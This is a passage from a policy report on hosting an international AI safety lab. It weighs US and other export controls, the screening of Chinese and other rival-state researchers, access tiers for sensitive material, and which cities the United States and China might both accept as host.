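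The legal doubts should give founders little comfort, because the models were unavailable for 18 days and no court had stopped the order by then. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Chips and remote access to them

Two parts of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), affect the lab. One requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A lab in Singapore would not be exempt, so it would need a licence for its own chips or have to rent computing from an American company there. Chips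 sent to London, Paris, Zurich or Montreal do not need this licence.

The other part covers data centres that rent out computing power. BIS had long accepted that renting time on a chip was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Supplying chips now requires a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to an organisation headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

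The controls depend on where the organisation is based, so a Chinese citizen who works for a lab in London can use its chips like anyone else there. A partner institute in Beijing could not use 1,000 of them over the internet without a licence. Data centres must also check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If China helped govern the lab, the lab's suppliers would probably ask about China's role.

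Buying chips inside China has become somewhat easier. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for certain chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales of each product to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States.

### What the other five hosts control

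None of the other five hosts has a general counterpart to the deemed-export rule.

| Host | Main law | Is showing technology to a foreign colleague an export? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Export Control Order 2008 | Not normally, but it can need a licence if it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction abroad |
| France | EU Regulation 2021/821 | Not for people who live there, but limits on technical assistance can apply to visitors where weapons or military uses are involved |
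| Switzerland | Goods Control Act 1996 | No general rule |
| Canada | Export and Import Permits Act | Not for civilian technology, but a separate programme limits access to defence goods |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 | No general rule |

All five do control intangible transfers, which means sending technology across a border by email, upload or remote login. A researcher who is allowed to read a file in the Paris office might therefore break French law by opening it on a trip to Wuhan. A lab with several sites also has to check transfers between them. EU rules let most technology move freely between Paris and Berlin, but sending the same file to Zurich or London, which are outside the EU, could require a licence.

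These countries also exempt published information and basic scientific research. The research exemption is narrower than the American one because it depends on the purpose of the work. Research with a specific practical aim doesn't qualify, even if the researchers intend to publish everything, and a good deal of AI safety research has such an aim. The narrower exemption will rarely matter, since none of the five countries appears to list ordinary model weights or documentation as controlled.

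US export rules apply to American technology in all five countries. A British court would not enforce them, but the United States could fine the lab or cut off its supplies, and the company that provided the technology would have to stop sharing it. Canada also puts US-origin goods and technology on its own control list, although a general permit covers exports to most destinations.

China's 2020 Export Control Law also contains a deemed-export rule, which covers controlled items that Chinese citizens and organisations provide to foreigners. If the lab tested an unreleased model from Alibaba, it might need the Chinese government's permission before its British staff could read the documentation.

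### One researcher in six cities

Suppose one of the 20 Chinese citizens at the example lab has no permanent residence outside China and joins a project to test an unreleased American model. The team uses the developer's unpublished documentation and runs its experiments on Nvidia chips.

The researcher can use the chips in any of the six cities without a licence. Deemed export rules cover technology and source code, but not hardware, and the new rule on remote access depends on where the lab is headquartered. The only difficulty is getting the chips to Singapore.

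Whether the documentation needs a licence depends on what it contains:

| City | Ordinary documentation | Documentation with listed technology | A model under an order like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | No licence | Licence for the researcher | Licence for every foreign colleague without a green card |
| London, Zurich and Paris | No licence | Perhaps a licence to reach the lab, then screening or a licence for the researcher | Licence for the whole lab |
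| Montreal | No licence | Usually no licence to reach the lab, then screening or a licence for the researcher | Licence for the whole lab |
| Singapore | No licence | More often a licence to reach the lab, then screening or a licence for the researcher | Licence for the whole lab |

The first column will usually apply. A description of the model's architecture, training and known faults is subject to US rules in all six cities but isn't on the control list.

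The second column applies if, for example, the documentation includes an unpublished method for growing a dangerous pathogen, which the developer used to grade the model's answers. The Bay Area is the worst of the six here because the lab would need a licence for the researcher. Outside the United States, the regulations let an employer that already has permission to hold the technology show it to a permanent employee from a third country without another licence, under certain conditions. Roughly, either the host government must have given the employee a security clearance, or the employer must have screened them for close ties to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Regular trips to China or a continuing salary from a Chinese employer would count against the researcher.

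In the third column, the other five cities do worse than the Bay Area. An order like June's would treat a lab in London as a foreign organisation, so the company couldn't give it any access, and even the lab's American staff would have to stop working on the model. In the Bay Area, a lab that was an American non-profit could keep its American staff on the project. A treaty organisation there would probably lose that advantage, because the US definition of a foreign person includes international organisations wherever they are.

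### Keeping people and documents apart

The simplest way for the lab to avoid needing a licence is never to receive the controlled technology. The developer can remove the pathogen method from the documentation before sending it, and most researchers testing the model would not need the method. If a few people do need it, the lab can store it separately, where only they can open it, and discuss it in meetings that only they attend. The Chinese researcher can still design tests, run the model and study results that contain no controlled technology.

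Suppose the lab has 20 teams of 10 people, and four of those teams need export-controlled material. If the lab's 20 Chinese citizens were spread evenly, about four of them would be on those teams and would have to change teams or work on a different part of the project. This would be a small disruption for the lab but unpleasant for those four people, particularly if the restricted projects are the ones that do most to advance careers.

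The lab doesn't need to keep Chinese citizens off all work on American models or refuse to hire them. Either policy would be simpler, but could be illegal in the United States. Export rules may require a licence for a particular task, but they don't give employers a general right to reject applicants because of their citizenship. The US Justice Department has penalised companies that used the rules to justify doing so.

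The lab should also prepare for a sudden order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls are much easier for the lab than for Anthropic, because the lab has only 200 technical staff and knows who they are. If it kept a record of each person's latest citizenship or permanent residence and the projects they could open, it could meet a 90-minute deadline without shutting everything down. The affected teams would still need other work, because leaving 40 people idle for 18 days would cost about €1 million.

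### Could a treaty organisation get a standing exemption?

A headquarters agreement can't provide an exemption from US export controls unless the United States is the host, and even then the agreement would have to mention export controls explicitly. Immunity might protect the lab from a fine, but an American company supplying the lab still has to obey its own government and will not send technical documentation without permission.

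The United States has made exceptions for whole organisations before. Its regulations let exporters send certain items without a licence to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, for their official work. Both inspect other countries, which gives Washington a reason to equip them that it wouldn't have for a research lab. The letter of 26 June, which is closer in subject, removed the licence requirement for named organisations, including for deemed exports and reexports, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But it covered a single model, and the organisations that Anthropic named publicly were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure.

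BIS could write a similar exception for the lab without asking Congress, and could withdraw it just as easily. Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to send American equipment to their chip factories in China until BIS revoked it in 2025. A commitment in the founding treaty would last longer, if the United States joined and ratified the treaty.

The US government would probably resist an exemption that included Chinese citizens, at least for pathogens and hacking tools. An exemption for everyone else would be much easier to get and would still protect 80 of the 100 foreign recruits from another order like June's. If the lab were outside the United States, it would protect the whole lab. The founders could ask for this exemption first, along with a promise of 30 days' notice before any change and permission to finish tests already under way. For Chinese staff, they could propose licences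 for named people on particular projects and attach the lab's separation plan to each application.

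## Admitting scientists from China and other rival states

An export licence determines what a Chinese scientist may read at the lab, but the scientist also needs permission to travel there. The host may refuse to admit a rival-state scientist, a researcher whose citizenship or employer ties them to a strategic competitor of the host or another funder. The rival state may also refuse to let them leave. Scientists from Russia and Iran face the same problem, but China has far more AI researchers than either country.

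The Economist sampled 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and got broadly similar results to the Carnegie study of the same conference. Half of the authors had begun their university studies in China, up from 29% in 2019, and 68% of that half now work there. About 34% of all authors therefore studied and work in China, while 16% studied there but work elsewhere. Chinese organisations employ 37% of authors, so the 16% make up about a quarter of everyone working outside China. Some of them have since changed citizenship, but a lab that ignored nationality would still have many Chinese staff without recruiting anyone from China.

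To hire from the 16%, the lab needs the host's permission. To hire from the 34%, it needs China's as well.

### Chinese researchers already abroad

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone to other countries. Because the group had only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%.

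This is better news for a lab in the United States than for one in London or Paris, because only three people in 100 moved to a third country in six years. A Bay Area site would help the lab hire American specialists, and probably Chinese ones too.

The study covers people who were already established in 2019, and younger researchers may behave differently. According to The Economist, 28% of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, compared with 12% in 2019. Those who spoke to the newspaper mentioned a strong job market and being near their families. Suspicion abroad may be another reason. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

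### How the six hosts screen researchers

In the United States, the best-known barrier is *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020). It suspends student (F) and exchange (J) visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", which turns civilian technology to military use. The government has never published a list of these organisations. According to Time, the government revoked about 1,000 visas under the order. The order has no end date, and no president has withdrawn it.

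The order doesn't cover H-1B or O-1 visas or green cards, so it would affect the lab's visiting postdocs more than its employees. It also exempts anyone the United States must admit under an international agreement. A treaty organisation in the Bay Area could use that exemption for its visitors if the United States had agreed to admit them.

US government funding may limit which Chinese scientists a lab can work with. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that its grants would no longer pay for work with Chinese institutions on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). Senior researchers on a grant also couldn't hold a post at a listed institution or take its money (Ohio State University, *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party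 lists*). The agency plans to apply the policy next year (GovCIO Media, *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*). Two years before the announcement, its head of research security had warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis, 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). Under the policy, a lab with an NSF grant could still employ Chinese citizens, but it couldn't use the grant for a project with a professor from a listed university.

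Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to get a security certificate unless they are nationals of one of 38 exempt countries. The UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence and computer science among these subjects. China isn't exempt, and neither are India and Brazil.

However, the scheme applies only to employers that also have a licence to sponsor foreign students, which in practice mostly means universities. A Chinese postdoc at Imperial College might need a certificate that the same person wouldn't need at an independent lab. Researchers with a Global Talent visa don't need a certificate for their jobs at all, according to the UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. If the lab were part of a university, staff on Skilled Worker visas would need a new certificate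 whenever their project or job title changed, and each one takes at least six weeks. In a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a minister said that officials finish 98% of about 35,000 applications a year within 30 working days. The other 700 or so take longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, described delays of up to six months and researchers who gave up and went to other countries.

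A London lab should also stay outside the civil service, whose nationality rules exclude nearly all Chinese citizens. These rules are a serious drawback of expanding the UK AI Security Institute into an international lab.

France screens researchers according to where they work. Many public laboratories, including some in computer science, contain protected research zones (*zones à régime restrictif*). The responsible ministry has to approve anyone, including French citizens, before they can work in one, and approval can take a couple of months. A new lab in Paris would not automatically be a protected zone, but it might be inside one if it moved into an Inria building.

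Swiss universities do most of the screening themselves. ETH Zurich tightened its rules for master's and doctoral applicants in October 2024, and Bloomberg reported that the change would affect Chinese applicants most. Swissinfo's *Swiss universities seek to stem tech espionage after Iranian scandal* reports that ETH has since reviewed about 1,250 applications and rejected more than 80, or 6% to 7%. ETH's rector, Günther Dissertori, says the analysis assesses risk and that origin only triggers a closer look. A working group he leads wants universities to share files on high-risk applicants, so that a candidate rejected by one couldn't apply to another. A lab in Zurich could set its own rules, but anyone with a joint post at ETH would also have to pass ETH's check.

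Since May 2024, Canada's federal research agencies have refused grants for research on sensitive technology, including AI, if anyone on the project is currently affiliated with or funded by one of about 100 named institutions, most of them Chinese. Someone who has left such an institution is eligible. Immigration officers can be stricter. In 2023 the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to Yuekang Li, a Chinese engineer admitted to a doctorate at the University of Waterloo. He had done nothing wrong, but was refused because Beijing might later pressure him to spy. An officer could apply the same reasoning to almost any young Chinese researcher heading for Montreal.

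Singapore doesn't seem to have a public screening scheme for foreign researchers. Chinese applicants for an Employment Pass go through the same points test as everyone else. With 20 Chinese citizens among 200 technical staff, the lab would be well below the 25% share at which these applicants would lose points for nationality. The government can still refuse a pass without giving detailed reasons.

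Iranians have a harder time entering most of these countries than Chinese citizens do. The United States has barred most Iranians from entering since June 2025, whatever their field.

### Getting out of China

New Chinese exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an unofficial translation, shows that the commerce ministry and other departments can now stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to three years but sets no time limit for this one. Officials don't have to tell the person about a ban if doing so could affect national security, so a researcher might first learn of it at the airport.

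Another clause is more worrying for people who already work abroad. If they break the law there in a way that harms China's national security and interests, the authorities can bar them from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. A Chinese employee of the lab who publicly disclosed a serious flaw in one of Alibaba's models would probably not have broken any law. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Nobody knows yet how strictly China will apply the rules. The Japanese company Timewell (2026) examined them and had found no detailed guidance or reported cases by 6 November.

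Officials also restrict travel less formally. Top AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to go abroad since earlier this year. Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). This isn't a blanket ban, and the reports come from unnamed sources who couldn't say whether the family requirement applies to every restricted employee. China already limited travel by nuclear scientists, heads of state-owned companies and important university researchers (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*).

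The lab therefore has little chance of hiring a senior engineer from DeepSeek unless Beijing approves, but its chances are better with new graduates. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report which suggests that ambitious Chinese researchers may now have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave.

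Working for an international organisation doesn't protect staff when they travel home. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister, was president of Interpol, the police organisation based in Lyon, when he disappeared on a visit to China in 2018. A Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. His case had more to do with Chinese politics than with his work at Interpol, but Interpol couldn't do much for him. The lab should at least suspend staff members' access to sensitive files before they travel home, and promise to keep paying any who can't get back.

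### ITER, CERN, NASA and SESAME

Four scientific bodies have had to decide whether to work with a rival state, with very different results.

China and Russia are full members of ITER, the fusion project, alongside the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine in 2022. The founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and the members supply most of their contributions as finished parts. One of ITER's large magnet coils left St Petersburg in November 2022, months into the war, and reached the site the following February. Without Russia, the other members would have had to find new suppliers for parts that take years to build.

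CERN could end its cooperation more easily because Russia was never a member. Russian institutes worked there under five-year agreements. The member states decided not to renew the last one, which expired on 30 November 2024, and about 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. Russian citizens employed by institutes elsewhere could continue. CERN angered many Ukrainians by also keeping its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental organisation near Moscow.

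Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese companies unless the agency first certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of leaking technology. This restriction, known as the Wolf Amendment, is a clause in the annual spending law. It concerns China as a state, but NASA has sometimes applied it to individuals. In 2013, officials turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference in California, then relented after other scientists threatened a boycott. In September 2025, NASA barred Chinese citizens with valid US visas from its buildings and networks. China has meanwhile built its own space station and brought back rock from the far side of the Moon. Supporters of the amendment can argue that China might have got further with NASA's help, though nobody can test this.

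SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan, has Israel, Iran, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority among its members, several of which don't recognise each other. Assassins killed two Iranian physicists connected with the project in 2010, and international sanctions have made it hard for Iran to pay its share, but SESAME opened in 2017 and is still running. Researchers mostly come for short visits to use the X-rays and then publish what they find, so members have few secrets to protect from each other.

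To exclude Russia, CERN's member states only had to let an agreement lapse, while ITER's would have had to rewrite a treaty and replace the parts Russia supplies. If founders want China in the lab for the long term, they should make it a full member with no renewal date and ask it to contribute something the lab would find hard to replace, such as early access to Chinese models. These terms would also make it hard to remove a member that stole from the lab. A sensible compromise would let a large majority of members suspend a state from restricted work without expelling it.

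The SESAME synchrotron is a less useful precedent than its reputation suggests, because while some of the AI safety lab's research would be as open as work at a synchrotron, its tests of unreleased AI models would be less open.

### Four admission policies

The lab could judge each applicant individually, take only people whom their government nominates, keep rival-state scientists on open projects, or exclude them.

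| Policy | Espionage risk | Pressure on families | Discrimination | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual merit | Depends on how well the lab controls access | Remains, and the lab has no official channel to raise it | Least | Least, apart from people China won't let out |
| State nomination | High, since the state chooses who comes | Easier exit, but the state controls the person's next job | Shuts out emigrants and critics | Many of the Chinese researchers already abroad |
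| Open projects only | Low | Lower, because there is less to demand | Obvious to everyone at the lab | Their help with the most sensitive problems |
| Exclusion | Closes one route out of several | Remains for naturalised staff | Most | About a fifth of the foreign recruits |

There is a serious argument for excluding scientists from rival states. As the British minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament, "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered." That would be true of copied model weights, and companies might share more with a lab that had no Chinese staff. The threat is real. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, of economic espionage for copying hundreds of confidential files about its AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a company in China. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office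 to hide one of his trips to China.

But the case also suggests that better monitoring might have caught him. Exclusion wouldn't stop hackers, or a Canadian employee who sells secrets to pay debts. It also wouldn't protect a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai, since officials in China can put pressure on the parents whatever passport their child holds. Exclusion would also be a large loss to the example lab, which would have to replace 20 of its 100 foreign recruits and have fewer people who could read Chinese developers' documentation or knew their engineers. Most of the American restrictions don't go this far. The new NSF policy, for instance, bars listed institutions and their employees, not all Chinese citizens.

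State nomination is probably the only way to recruit senior people from China's leading companies, and it gives Beijing a reason to support the lab. But nominees depend on the government that sent them. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator on secondment to the United Nations in New York, asked for asylum in 1983. The UN didn't renew his contract when it expired that December, and a UN tribunal upheld the decision. The lab could accept some nominees on fixed terms, but it should choose them from a list of more candidates than it needs and be free to keep them if they fall out with their government.

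Restricting all scientists from rival states to open projects would be simple to run and would reassure companies. Many scientists would accept such a job, since much of the lab's research will be open anyway. But the rule goes by citizenship, so it would treat a Chinese citizen who had lived in London since the age of 18 as a greater risk than a French citizen who had just left a Russian military institute.

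Judging people individually is fairer, but most of the people whom screening rejects will be innocent. Suppose that 2 out of 1,000 applicants intend to steal secrets, and that a check catches one of them and wrongly rejects 6% of everyone else. It then rejects about 60 honest people to catch one spy, and admits the other spy. The 2 in 1,000 is invented, and universities like ETH also reject people for military ties or for working in a sensitive field. But no realistic figure makes screening good enough to rely on alone. The United States has had similar trouble with prosecutions. Its China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to charges against more than two dozen academics, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that many such cases collapsed.

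Individual merit is still the best of the four as a general rule, as long as the lab also limits what each person can access. The limits matter more than the hiring check because they also protect against people who become a risk later.

### Tiered access and its weak points

Under tiered access, the lab hires people on merit and then decides separately what each of them may see. It could have four levels:

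| Level | Material | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Published work and models anyone can download | Everyone, including visitors |
| Internal | Drafts and unpublished results | All employees, after an ordinary background check |
| Restricted | Companies' confidential documents, records of dangerous abilities | Named people on one project, after a full check |
| Sealed | Weights of unreleased models, working methods for causing serious harm | A few people, always in pairs, on machines that don't allow copying |

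The full check should apply to staff from every country and cover each person's ties, including present employers, outside income, past military research and promises to return to a particular job. The University of Copenhagen's *Procedures for security screenings at UCPH* (2025) is a partial model because it covers both a person's connection to a risk country and how critical the research is. The university also rechecks people when they extend their stay. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, uses several criteria to assess foreign applicants to its master's and doctoral programmes, and no single criterion is enough to exclude someone. If four of the example lab's 20 teams need restricted material, the lab would have to check 40 people. At two weeks per person, the checks would occupy two staff for most of a year.

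Limits on access also protect Chinese staff. An official in Shanghai has less reason to threaten the parents of a scientist who clearly can't open the files. The lab should therefore publish its access rules and require two people to approve any transfer of sealed material, so that pressuring one person isn't enough to get it.

The design's most obvious weakness is that a researcher who knows how a model failed will be tempted to explain it over lunch to a colleague who has the right expertise but not the right clearance. Such conversations are much of the reason for putting them in the same building, so the lab would lose some of the benefit of a single campus if it enforced the rules strictly.

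Managers will also tend to restrict too much, because they take the blame for a leak but not for a project that lacked the right person. To counter this, the lab could make every restriction expire after six months unless somebody justifies it again. It could also cap the share of projects above the internal level, though a cap would cause trouble in a year when several dangerous models arrived together.

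A check of personal ties can become a nationality ban in practice. Suppose 20% of the lab's other staff have access to restricted work. If the lab treated its 20 Chinese citizens the same way, it would expect about four of them to have access. The chance that none would is only about 1% (0.8^20), so finding none would be a clear warning. Finding two or fewer would be weak evidence, because that would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. American licence rules will lower the number anyway, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gap the lab caused. An appeals panel could review individual cases if it were allowed to see the evidence.

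Vetting these scientists may be the hardest part to arrange, because the best information about an applicant's ties often belongs to an intelligence service, which may tell the lab only that it objects. If any funding state can block someone without giving reasons, the United States could block all the Chinese staff and China could block anyone who had criticised it. The founders could let governments object only to restricted and sealed access, and require them to show their reasons to a small panel of judges with security clearance from several member states. A government that refused to show its reasons would lose its objection, but could still tell its own companies not to share anything with the lab.

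## Finding a host that the United States and China both accept

A state that dislikes the host can stay out of the lab, or join and contribute little. Real acceptance would require the United States to pay a share, let American companies send the lab unreleased models, and license chips for the lab where the law requires it. It would require China to let scientists leave and to give the lab early access to Chinese models. Neither government appears to have named a city it would accept, so the best evidence is how each has treated these hosts in other matters.

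Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. That seems right for rules, because the most advanced developers are in those two countries. The need for both is less obvious for a research lab, which could do useful work with only one of them as a member.

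### Four meanings of neutrality

People who recommend a neutral host may be thinking of its legal status, its alliances, its treatment of visitors or its independence in technology. A city can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Legal neutrality is a state's formal commitment to stay out of wars. The European powers recognised Switzerland's in 1815, and Austria adopted its own in 1955. A neutral state may not give military help to either side in a war, but it may impose sanctions. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. China could react the same way if Switzerland joined sanctions against it in a crisis over Taiwan. So far Switzerland has been more careful with China, and did not adopt the EU's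 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang.

Alliances are easier to check. Britain, France and Canada belong to NATO, while Switzerland, Austria and Singapore do not. But Singapore has let the US Navy use its bases since 1990, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022.

Equal entry means that American and Chinese colleagues can enter the host country on the same terms. Neither group needs a visa for a short visit to Singapore, while Britain, France, Switzerland, Austria and Canada require one only from Chinese citizens. A headquarters agreement like CERN's could equalise entry elsewhere, so a host's record of admitting delegates it dislikes may matter more than its ordinary visa rules. In July 2022 Britain refused visas to Russian lawmakers who wanted to attend a Birmingham meeting of the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a European security organisation. Seven months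 later Austria admitted Russian lawmakers to the assembly's session in Vienna, although some were under EU sanctions. Austria said that hosting the OSCE obliged it to admit them.

The American record on visas is worse. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved a debate from New York to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused visas to his successor, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials. Canada has a more ordinary problem. When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, Canadian officials refused or delayed visas for dozens of African AI researchers.

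Technological independence means that neither power can cut off the lab's chips or models, and no host has it. The neutral countries have done worse than the allies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given Britain, France and Canada nearly free access to American chips while capping sales to Switzerland, Austria, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Washington has dropped that rule, but its November 2026 rule requires licences for Singapore. The allies get better access partly because they follow American policy. Britain, France and Canada all added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology in 2024, broadly in step with Washington.

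Switzerland has an unusually strong public research base for its size. Respondents in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) pointed to the Alps supercomputer, the open language model Apertus and the country's two federal technology institutes, though Alps runs on Nvidia chips.

| Host | Legally neutral? | Alliances | Visa for a short visit | Access to American chips |
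|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva and Zurich | Yes | None | Chinese visitors only | No licence now, caps under the 2025 rule |
| Singapore | No | None, but hosts US ships | Neither | Licence |
| Vienna | Yes | None, but in the EU | Chinese visitors only | No licence now, caps under the 2025 rule |
| Montreal | No | NATO | Chinese visitors only | No licence |
| London and Paris | No | NATO | Chinese visitors only | No licence |
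| Abu Dhabi | No | None, but a US defence partner | Neither in advance | Licence |

Abu Dhabi is on the list because the Emirates have money for AI and will host the 2028 AI summit, according to Swissinfo. It has already had to choose between American and Chinese technology. In 2024 its main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion.

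### Where the two powers already meet and work

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint statement. In 2026 they met without a third-country host, discussing AI and trade in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

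The United States and China seem willing to meet in NATO capitals. They held their 2025 trade talks in London, Stockholm and Madrid, as well as in Geneva and Kuala Lumpur.

Permanent organisations are better evidence of which hosts both countries accept than meetings, which last a couple of days. The United States and China both belong to ITER, in France. The UN's civil aviation agency is based in Montreal, and a Chinese official, Fang Liu, ran it from 2015 to 2021. For much of that time, Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, was on bail in Vancouver, where Canadian police had arrested her at the request of the United States. The American and Chinese central banks both belong to the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

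None of these bodies handles anything as sensitive as the weights of an unreleased model. China's willingness to help build a fusion reactor in France shows that it has no general objection to a host in NATO, but doesn't prove that it would let its engineers test AI models in Paris.

Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request is still a problem for Montreal, since a Chinese engineer who once worked for a sanctioned company might fear being detained there too. Choosing a legally neutral country wouldn't entirely remove that worry. Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich in 2015, also at Washington's request. Functional immunity wouldn't protect the engineer from arrest over earlier work, because it covers only what staff do for the lab.

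If the founders need both powers as full members, Switzerland looks like the best choice. Its law can give a lab strong protection without a treaty, and both powers already belong to several organisations there. Both have diplomatic missions in Geneva, but the lab could have its offices in Zurich, where the researchers are, because the federal government doesn't reserve legal privileges for Geneva. Singapore treats visitors more equally, and would be a close second if the founders could settle its chip licences in advance. Vienna has decades of experience as a host, but EU sanctions and export rules apply there, and it has fewer AI employers than Zurich.

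### How Geneva got CERN and Vienna got the IAEA

CERN is a limited precedent for bringing rivals together, because all 12 founding members were European and none belonged to the Soviet bloc. In October 1952 they chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. Swiss neutrality attracted them, but local communists argued that nuclear research would endanger it and forced a referendum, which CERN won in June 1953 by 16,539 votes to 7,332. CERN's convention, signed a few days later, rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results public. The AI safety lab couldn't promise the Swiss the same openness, because it would have to keep some of its findings about dangerous models secret.

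The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer match, because the United States and the Soviet Union both helped found it. Its host, Austria, had only recently become neutral, which it did to get Soviet troops to leave. Austrian leaders promised Moscow in April 1955 that they would follow the Swiss model of neutrality, and parliament passed the neutrality law that October, after the occupation had ended. Austria then campaigned to host the new agency, and the members confirmed Vienna as its headquarters in October 1957.

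The agency's first director general was Sterling Cole, an American congressman, although Soviet diplomats had wanted someone from a neutral country. It's unclear whether anyone explicitly traded the choice of city for the choice of director. But the lab's founders could make such a trade, for example by letting whichever country likes the host less choose the first director.

### Rival bids to host AI bodies

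Governments are already competing to host international work on AI. Geneva will hold the next AI summit, the fifth in a series that began in Britain, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, as the government's delegate. Her tasks include helping to launch initiatives that could come out of the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In July 2026 the city also hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

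The people ICT4Peace consulted were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no action. A lab would be something concrete to announce, and a former head of CERN would be a natural person to propose it. But Switzerland doesn't mention one in its published plans for the summit.

China has gone further and founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai. 29 countries signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). China had proposed it only a year earlier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Venezuela among the founders, and describes the body as a way to shape governance outside the UN system.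 The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

WAICO's stated aims are cooperation and governance, so it doesn't compete directly with the lab for researchers. But it gives Beijing an alternative if the terms on offer in Zurich or London are unattractive. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split AI standards. A lab funded only by America's allies would add to that risk, since WAICO might develop its own safety tests in Shanghai and neither side would trust the other's results.

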